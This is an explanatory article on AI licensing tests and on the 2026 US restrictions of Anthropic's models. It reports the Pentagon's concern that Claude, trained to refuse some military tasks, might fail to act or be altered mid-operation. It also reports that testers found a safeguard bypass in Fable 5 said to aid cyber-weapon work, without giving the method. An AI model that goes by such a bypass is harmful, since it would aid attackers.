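# Consistency of legal licensing standards for advanced AI across regulators

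## Background: what a licensing test is and how decisions can conflict

Licensing standards for advanced artificial intelligence are the legal conditions on which a public authority permits, restricts or refuses the deployment of an AI model. They chiefly concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time and which legislators often define by the computing power used to train them. A developer tends to offer such a model in many countries at once, and within one country a safety regulator, a trade ministry, a security agency and a court may all have some say over it. These bodies work from different statutes, so one must decide whether the model poses too great a risk, another whether it threatens national security, and another whether its release would harm the national interest. Two of them can therefore reach opposite decisions on the same model.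 Legislators can try to prevent such conflicts with a shared standard, a single statutory test that every authority must apply. Whether that works depends on how tests are built and why authorities disagree. Nuclear power, spaceflight and foreign investment have had such tests for much longer than AI has, and their wording shows the choices that a legislator faces.

### Licences and similar instruments

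A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity may begin or continue. Under the UK's *Space Industry Act 2018*, for example, anyone who launches a rocket from the United Kingdom without a licence or an exemption commits an offence, even if the launch is safe. For AI, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this idea "approval regulation", under which the developer must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before a regulator lets it put the product on the market. The paper's models are the US agencies that certify aircraft designs, approve medicines and license nuclear reactors.

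Registration puts a product or a firm on an official record. In its pure form, the registrar checks only that the file is complete and cannot reject a product on its merits. If officials can refuse registration after judging the product, and the product cannot launch without it, registration is in effect a licence. In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer or a private inspection body checks the product against requirements already set by law or a technical standard. Authorities do not decide on individual products before sale, but they monitor the market and can order a withdrawal later.

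An export licence is a true licence, but it covers the transfer of goods, software or know-how across a border or to a foreign national. The same item may be unrestricted at home. An emergency suspension order reverses the usual starting point, because the activity is lawful until an authority stops it, and the authority has to justify stopping it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department combined the two when it used export-control powers to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models of the US developer Anthropic. Anthropic said that it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the outcome as a licensing regime in effect, and an arbitrary one, since the decision was based on neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold.

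A duty to disclose is lighter than any of these. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require anyone to approve the model. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sketches how such duties could grow into licensing. Governments would first require notice of a large training run, then a risk assessment, and later approval of the run itself. Finally, they would add a "release gate", where regulators authorise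 deployment based on independent tests.

As of December 2026, few jurisdictions require developers to get permission before deploying an advanced model. China comes closest, since providers of many public generative AI services must register before launch. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025 but does not require a licence for release. Britain tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute and otherwise relies on existing regulators' powers. Japan and South Korea have framework laws on AI, and Singapore runs an evaluation sandbox. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that only about one-fifth had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. The United States has no licensing statute for AI, though bills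 before Congress would create one, and Mark and Scher argue that federal agencies could not set up approval regulation without new legislation. It does have a pre-release review that is voluntary in name but backed by the threat of immediate export controls, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. In late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). A month later, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review framework was close to final but its definition of a frontier model was still uncertain. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

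### The parts of a statutory test

A statutory test is a condition, written in law, that an authority must find is met before it grants, refuses, suspends or restricts a licence. The test is often a single phrase, but it has to settle seven matters. Officials or judges will later settle any that the legislature leaves open.

Licensing tests can differ in the activity they cover. Mark and Scher separate three stages at which the state could require approval of an AI model: training, release of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run it), and access through an interface to the developer's own computers. A test that applies only to release would not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use. Tests can also differ in the harm they count, which may be as narrow as radiation injury or as broad as damage to the economy, and in how large and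 likely that harm must be. A law may set numerical thresholds for size and likelihood, or it may use an adjective such as "unreasonable" or "acceptable" and leave the number to officials. It may also allow or forbid the licensing authority to weigh benefits and costs against the harm.

A legislature sets the burden of proof by requiring the authority to be satisfied either that an activity is safe before allowing it or that it is harmful before stopping it. When the evidence is strong, both rules lead to the same decision. When it is thin, as it usually is for a new technology, the first rule leads to refusal and the second to permission. The law also has to name the deciding authority, which is the agency, minister, court or official whose finding settles whether the test is met. It must then set how much of that finding a court may reopen. Judges may check only that the authority followed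 a fair procedure and stayed within the statute, or they may reconsider the merits.

### A risk test: "adequate protection"

Commercial reactors in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act requires applicants to supply the information the Commission needs to find that the facility "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" (*License applications*, U.S. Code). The U.S. Supreme Court read this as requiring a positive finding before a reactor may operate (*Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, 1961), so doubt counts against the applicant.

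Congress never defined "adequate". Bickwit (1979), the NRC's general counsel, worked out its meaning from case law and practice in a memorandum to the commissioners, *Adequate Protection of the Health and Safety of the Public*. "Adequate protection" covers radiological risk, is narrower than "the public interest", and does not require zero risk. In 1954 two members of Congress, Holifield and Price, objected that the licensing standards ignored the public's interest in cheap electricity, and wanted each licence to depend on a positive benefit. Congress deliberately kept the standard narrow and passed the bill without that change.

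The role of cost was much less clear. During hearings on the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, two officials of the Atomic Energy Commission described different tests when explaining the same statutory phrase. A senator had asked whether the agency ever let cost stand in the way of the newest safety devices. Manning Muntzing, its director of regulation, answered that safety came first and that the industry had to bear the economic penalty. William Anders, a commissioner, immediately added that it would be irresponsible not to balance the gain in safety against its cost.

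Bickwit concluded that the Commission could consider costs to ratepayers and the need for power so long as safety stayed paramount. Eight years later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled otherwise in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It held that the NRC may not consider cost when it sets or enforces the adequate level of protection, and may do so only for measures beyond that level. The court struck down a rule on upgrades to existing reactors because the rule let the NRC consider cost in decisions about adequate protection.

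The judges treated this as a question about what the statute means and answered it themselves, but they did not try to determine how much protection is adequate. The Commission decides that, and its regulations supply numbers, including a limit of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in accident analysis. But the regulations do not hold every applicant to the same detailed method. In 2026 the NRC opened an optional licensing route, Part 53, which Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes as far more flexible than the existing routes. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants who take it propose their own risk measures and performance targets. Although the words "adequate protection" have not changed since 1954, what an applicant has to show to satisfy them has changed repeatedly.

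### A security test: "inimical to the common defense"

The Atomic Energy Act also contains a security test, which appears in its barest form in the rule on source material, chiefly uranium and thorium. Under *42 USC 2099*, the NRC may not license the transfer, import or export of this material if, "in the opinion of the Commission", doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. The text does not specify how large or how likely the harm must be, and it does not mention benefits. The burden is also the reverse of the reactor test's, because the prohibition takes effect only once the Commission has formed an adverse opinion.

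Because the legal condition is the Commission's opinion, a challenger would probably gain little by showing that a particular export was harmless. A more promising argument would be that the Commission could not rationally have held that opinion, but this is much harder to prove, especially when the evidence is secret. Officials also have some discretion over which threats count. In *Siegel v. AEC*, a 1968 case that Bickwit discusses, a federal court upheld a regulation that did not require nuclear plants to withstand attacks by foreign enemies. The court accepted that designing for such attacks would have stifled the civilian industry.

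### National-interest tests

British space law sets other licensing conditions besides national security. Under the Space Industry Act, the regulator may grant a licence only if satisfied that doing so "will not impair the national security of the United Kingdom", "is consistent with the international obligations of the United Kingdom", and "is not contrary to the national interest". A separate section on safety requires the applicant to take all reasonable steps to make risks to the public as low as reasonably practicable, and the remaining risk "must be acceptable". The Civil Aviation Authority, which assesses applications, lists all of these conditions along with environmental impact.

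The UK's Outer Space Act 1986 required only that licensed activities not endanger health, safety or property, be consistent with international obligations, and not impair national security. The 2018 Act added the national interest, which must therefore include something beyond safety, treaties and security, but the grant conditions do not define it. An applicant who meets all the conditions still has no right to a licence, since the regulator may grant one "if the regulator thinks fit".

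Australia applies both a national-interest test and a national-security test to foreign investment, so the difference between them is unusually easy to see there. Its statute defines neither term. According to the Australian Government's *Australia's Foreign Investment Policy* (2026), the Treasurer, the country's senior economic minister, decides each case. Under the security test, the Treasurer considers how far an investment affects Australia's ability to protect its strategic and security interests, with advice from the security agencies. The national-interest test includes security and adds competition, tax revenue, effects on the economy and the community, the character of the investor, and consistency with other government policy. The weight of each factor varies with the target of the investment. A buyer who raises no security concern but plans to route profits through a low-tax country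 could pass the security test and fail the national-interest test. Monetary and control thresholds largely determine which test an investment faces, and officials use only the national-interest test wherever it applies, according to the Australian Government's *National security*.

The broader test includes consistency with government policy, so what it covers can change when policy changes. For investments in data centres, Australian policy now refers to the expectations in the National AI Plan and gives priority, where possible, to proposals that match them. This gave the Treasurer a new consideration without Parliament having to amend the statute.

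Britain and Australia both use the phrase "contrary to the national interest", but they place the burden on opposite sides. The British regulator must be satisfied that a licence is not contrary to the national interest. The Australian Treasurer starts from a presumption that proposals should proceed, and may prohibit an investment only if satisfied that it is contrary to the national interest. A decision-maker who remains unsure must therefore refuse the licence in Britain but cannot prohibit the investment in Australia. The parts of all four wordings compare as follows.

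| Part of the test | US reactors: adequate protection | US source material: security | UK spaceflight: national interest | Australian investment: national interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Radiological harm to the public | Harm to defence and security, or to health and safety | Undefined | Undefined, with factors listed in policy |
| Size and likelihood | "Adequate", with numbers in regulations | None stated | None stated | None stated |
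| Benefits and costs | Costs excluded up to the adequate level | Not mentioned | Left open | Weighed |
| Decider unsure | Refusal | Permission | Refusal | Permission |
| Deciding authority | The Commission | The Commission | The regulator, with a minister's consent | The Treasurer |

National-interest tests leave the widest discretion because they do not limit which considerations are relevant. A risk test limits the authority to certain kinds of harm, and a security test, though vague, limits it to one field of government. Under a national-interest test, the authority can consider any consequence for the country, good or bad, and has no common unit for weighing tax revenue against security or jobs against foreign control. The decision-maker is often a minister, who can legitimately take their own political priorities into account.

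Courts consequently have little to measure the decision against. The Federal Court of Australia once set aside an order that forced a foreign owner to sell, but only on the procedural ground that the owner had not been warned that alleged visa violations might count in the decision. On the substance, the court found no basis for finding that the decision-maker lacked the required belief that the purchase was contrary to the national interest. Outsiders find such decisions hard to predict for the same reason. After the Treasurer blocked the Singapore Exchange's takeover of ASX Limited, which runs the Australian stock exchange, the University of New South Wales commentary *The “National Interest Test” and Australian Foreign Investment Laws* called the test both a strength and a weakness of the country's policy and noted that the Treasurer had taken the unusual step of publishing reasons.

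### How decisions come to conflict

Authorities may disagree about a model because they ask different questions. In Australia, the competition regulator can approve a takeover that the Treasurer blocks on security grounds, without either having made a mistake. The statute does not always make this difference clear, as Muntzing and Anders showed when they gave a senator two accounts of "adequate protection".

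Regulators may also ask the same question but set different thresholds. Suppose two regulators accept an estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a major cyberattack. If one tolerates a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 and the other up to 1 in 100, the first will refuse a license and the second will grant one. Adjectives like "acceptable" make such conflicts more likely because each regulator has to choose its own number.

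Regulators may also judge the same facts differently. Suppose both set the threshold at a risk of 1 in 1,000. One team has watched testers defeat the model's safeguards and puts the risk at 1 in 200. The other has read the same test report, doubts that the method would work outside a laboratory, and puts the risk at 1 in 5,000. This kind of disagreement can also arise within a single agency when different officials handle similar files. A clearly worded shared standard resolves differences over which question to ask and, if it fixes a threshold, differences over where to set it, but it cannot make two people interpret a test report in the same way.

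Governments sometimes deal with that last difficulty by having one authority adopt another's finding. When an investor in Australia also needs clearance from the competition regulator, the Treasury uses that regulator's decision for the competition part of the national-interest test and gives no approval until the decision is made. The United States is developing a similar approach for nuclear reactors. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the departments of Energy and Defense can authorise noncommercial ones, such as demonstration projects (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). A presidential order directs the NRC to review only the new risks of commercial use when one of those departments has already tested a design, and the NRC has proposed a rule for doing so (Federal Register, 2026). This approach makes decisions more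 consistent, but it also carries any mistake in the first review into the second.

Many conflicting licensing decisions create no legal difficulty for a developer. A licence permits an activity but does not require it, so if one authority grants a licence and another refuses, the developer can comply with both by staying out of the market, or out of the part that the refusal covers. Decisions truly conflict only when one authority requires what another forbids. This would happen if a foreign government demanded access to an unreleased AI model for testing while the developer's home government prohibited sharing it. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished US framework contains such a prohibition. Even in such a case, the developer could often avoid the conflict by leaving one country's market. Leaving would not help if one authority ordered it to preserve records it already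 held and another ordered it to delete them.

When authorities' decisions conflict but a developer can comply with all of them, the strictest decision prevails. If an activity needs every authority's consent, one refusal stops it. If the authorities all use the same estimate of risk, the effective ceiling is the lowest that any of them sets. With ceilings of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, only products with an estimated risk below 1 in 10,000 go ahead, and the two more lenient ceilings have no effect. If the authorities assess different things, a product must satisfy all of them, and the strictest authority may differ from one product to the next.

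The Space Industry Act builds this effect into a single licence. When the Civil Aviation Authority acts as regulator, it may grant a licence only with the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, so either can block a launch. To revoke the licence later, it must consult the minister but does not need the minister's consent.

A legislature that wants a different result has to remove someone's veto. It can create a single decider whom other bodies advise but cannot block, as Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board advises the Treasurer. It can also write an exclusivity clause, which makes one statute or authority the only lawful source of a given kind of restriction. The Atomic Energy Act has had that effect on American states. In *Northern States Power v. Minnesota*, another case in Bickwit's memorandum, a federal appeals court held in 1971 that states could not impose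 their own limits on radioactive discharges from nuclear plants. The judges reasoned that states with this power might be so over-protective that they stunted an industry Congress meant to encourage, and that only uniform standards from a national agency could balance protection against the industry's growth.

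## The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026

Between March and June 2026, two US departments used three statutes against Anthropic. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded the company from its supply chain under two procurement laws. The Department of Commerce then restricted the company's two newest models under export control law. Congress did not write any of these laws with AI licensing in mind, and each has its own test, procedure and route to court.

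### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

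Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes.

The older of the two statutes, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that hostile code could enter military systems through a global supply chain. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The Secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Secretary must then explain to Congress which alternatives were considered.

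Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has the same condition about less intrusive measures but defines the risk more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the risk can come from "any person", and that it is enough that this person may "otherwise manipulate" the product. Neither definition states how likely the harm must be.

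Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that its contract terms amounted to an operational veto. He also wrote that the risk grew during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems, and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might deliver a future version with hidden changes.

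### Two court cases over one dispute

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit in Washington and one in a trial court in California. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while challenges to a Section 3252 designation begin in an ordinary trial court.

The first ruling came in the California case, where Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 against the President's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

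On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the other case. The judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and they expedited the case. But they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, the Pentagon's exclusion was in force under one statute while a court blocked it under the other.

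Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on August 27. She read Section 3252 as a law about covert attacks that does not apply to a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so only the Pentagon's loss of trust set Anthropic apart. Lin reasoned that if this were enough, the statute would place no real limit on the Secretary. She also found that the wrong official had made the risk assessment, since the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. She doubted that the stated reasons were the real ones. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

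On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. On this reading, the statute concerns how a supplier affects a product's function, whatever the motive. The majority noted that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from working for government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed.

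Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts because it takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review commentary extends this argument to software companies that can cut off customers for non-payment, which might also count as supply-chain risks.

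The courts split partly because the statutes differ. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive on Anthropic's part, but held that Section 4713 did not require one. Both statutes do require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the courts disagreed about how much the Secretary had to show to support it. Lin found that Hegseth had merely restated the required finding, with no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Secretary could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude.

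The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech. Lin concluded that officials had made an example of Anthropic for criticising them in public. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the company's advocacy and its exclusion, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Both cases concerned actions the same officials took within a few days, but Lin was also judging the February 27 announcements and drew much of her evidence of motive from their language.

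Both rulings still stood in late November 2026. Lin's injunction is now permanent, and in October National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in that case. The Section 4713 exclusion remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

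The rulings conflict, but "the government only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A contractor can comply with both by keeping Claude out of its Pentagon work, so the stricter ruling prevails.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

The Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Fable 5, a model for the general public, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart, shortly after their release. In a June 12 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It shut down both models worldwide that evening because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

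The government did not publish the legal basis for the export order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rozenshtein, a law professor, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but he considered the legal case for the order much more plausible than the case for the Pentagon's designation.

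The regulations cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. The regulations allow such letters when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to listed uses or users, such as weapons programmes. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

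How well this law fits an AI model depends on what BIS meant to control. Model weights fit it best, because they are technology that someone can copy and take abroad. But the weights of Fable 5 stayed on Anthropic's servers and ordinary users never received them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff. BIS could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. The claim that using a model remotely is itself an export is the hardest to defend, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to online software, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

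The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the method could help make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

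Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

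Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the government has not published its evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A member asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the decision was not based on a phone call and that BIS had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he said this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department, but he did not describe what it had found.

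If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, BIS was treating similar models differently. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. There might have been good reasons for this, such as some models' safeguards being easier to defeat. But without a published threshold, neither OpenAI nor a court could tell whether GPT-5.5 was permitted.

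After negotiations, Lutnick lifted most of the restrictions in another letter at the end of June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations in the United States.

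A company has little chance of overturning such a letter in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the main judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which Lin had examined the Pentagon's reasons. Anthropic could have argued that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it could not have asked a judge to set the letter aside because its reasoning was arbitrary.

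### How departments review an ordinary export licence

Under Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, the departments of State, Defense and Energy have the right to review any application for a normal export licence that Commerce receives. If the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees until one of them or the President settles it.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
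|---|---|---|
| Initial check and referral | Commerce | 9 days |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy each advise approval or denial | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of officials at assistant-secretary level | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the department heads | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
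| President | The President | 5 days to appeal |

The periods add up to 90 days, the order's overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. If a department does not respond within its 30 days, Commerce treats its silence as consent, and the department can no longer object at that stage.

Suppose Defense wants to deny a licence and the other three departments want to grant it. The chair of the Operating Committee hears all four and approves the licence. Defense can appeal, but a Senate-confirmed official has to sign the appeal and give its legal basis. Defense then loses three to one in the advisory committee and, unless another department changes its mind, again on the board. Its final appeal is to the President. Unlike the British minister under the Space Industry Act, a single department therefore cannot veto a licence, but it can make increasingly senior officials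 answer its objection. The exporter receives one answer from the four departments, even if their concerns differ.

Executive Order 12981 governs licence applications. An is-informed letter comes earlier, when BIS decides that a company needs a licence. Kessler told the committee that BIS does not necessarily use the same interagency process for these letters and does not need State, Defense and Energy to sign off. No interagency review took place before the June letter. If Anthropic had applied for licences to serve foreign users, the three departments could have reviewed those applications. But the models were already offline by then, so the letter mattered most to the company, and Commerce could issue it by itself.

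The Atlantic Council article proposes a different division of work, in which CAISI would test models and BIS could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. CAISI already evaluates frontier models under agreements with developers but has no power to restrict them. The article warns that developers may stop disclosing information to CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a ban, so it argues that thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

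In 2010 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, presented the Obama administration's plan for a single export licensing agency with a single list of controlled items. At the time, as now, Commerce licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, State licensed weapons, and Treasury handled transactions with sanctioned countries. Exporters could struggle to work out which department was responsible for a product. The administration needed Congress to merge the departments' powers, because they came from separate statutes. It moved many less sensitive military items from State's list to Commerce's and set up a centre to coordinate enforcement, but Congress never created the agency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 kept the division between Commerce and State.

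Such an agency would have given Anthropic a single office to deal with over exports, but it would not have affected the Pentagon's designation, which concerned government purchases.

### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach to new models. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, directed agencies to design a framework that would let developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are covered, using classified benchmarks. Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency were to design the framework with the NSA, while the standards institute that houses CAISI had only a consulting role.

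The order states that it is not intended to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the June 12 letter as a stark contradiction of this promise. As policy, the two are hard to reconcile. Legally, though, the disclaimer limits only what its own section of the order authorises. BIS used separate powers that Congress had already granted, which the disclaimer did not affect.

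OpenAI, the next developer with a major release, previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 and told the government which partners were taking part. It said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress argues that these events together amount to licensing in practice, though no single step creates a licensing regime. The government sets standards that a model must meet, influences who may use it early, and determines when the public gets it, but no statute gives it this role. The Center also fears favouritism, since officials who work in secret could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's. It accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow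 temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review.

The administration describes its system as voluntary and the Fable 5 order as an exception. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to work with officials. At the July hearing, Kessler pointed to the June order as the current framework and said he expected further rules. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

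Kessler openly described export controls as an incentive to join a voluntary programme, which supports the Center's argument better than OpenAI's behaviour does. OpenAI might have agreed to a cautious launch for its own reasons, although Altman's comment suggests reluctance. Under a strict definition, Commerce did impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only for foreign access. GPT-5.6 needed no licence, though OpenAI risked receiving a letter like Anthropic's if it went ahead.

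An informal approval of this kind lacks most parts of a statutory test. The public does not know what level of risk leads to a refusal or who has to prove what, and a developer asked to wait has no formal decision to appeal. Members of Congress have introduced several bills in response, including the FRONTIER Act.

### Conflicting decisions or different questions

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department had mostly different concerns. The Pentagon worried that Claude would refuse military tasks, while Commerce worried that Fable 5 would comply with requests from hackers. Anthropic could try to satisfy both because it supplies national security customers with separate models and terms of use. Both departments cited national security, so that justification alone is a poor guide to what an authority is deciding.

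The Pentagon's supply-chain designation is hard to reconcile with an earlier decision by its own security agency. Before the dispute, that agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were already in place. A facility clearance and a supply-chain designation have different legal tests, but both concern whether the government can trust a company with sensitive work. Lin's order mentions no new technical discovery about Claude in the months before the designation, but the relationship between the company and the department had changed.

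Within days of the President's directive, many agencies stopped using Claude, including the Treasury and the State Department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also refused a request to authorise a Claude model. These decisions give little independent support to the Pentagon's assessment, because the agencies said they were following the President's instruction and did not claim to have examined the model themselves.

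News reports in April said that the NSA and NASA had nonetheless begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and that the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies use it. Lin had by then blocked the government-wide ban, so civilian agencies were free to use the model. The NSA's position was more awkward because it is part of the Department of Defense, whose Section 4713 exclusion was still in force. However, the department had given itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

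Judges disagreed about what this continued use showed. Lin found it inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The D.C. Circuit regarded the government's remaining work with the company as limited and gave it little weight. The reports suggest that some officials considered the risk manageable with measures short of a complete exclusion. They do not prove that the Pentagon's fear was insincere, because an agency can reasonably use a risky supplier for defensive research while keeping it out of weapons systems.

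Within the Commerce Department, CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, while BIS restricted two of them. These roles are compatible because agreeing to test a model does not imply approving it.

A shared standard would have helped with only some of these inconsistencies. If both procurement statutes had defined supply-chain risk the same way, the two courts would have had one less reason to disagree, but they could still have differed over Hegseth's motives and how seriously he had to consider alternatives. A shared standard also would not have settled whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5. BIS had to make that comparison under one set of regulations and has never explained it publicly.

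## The competing tests in bills before the US Congress

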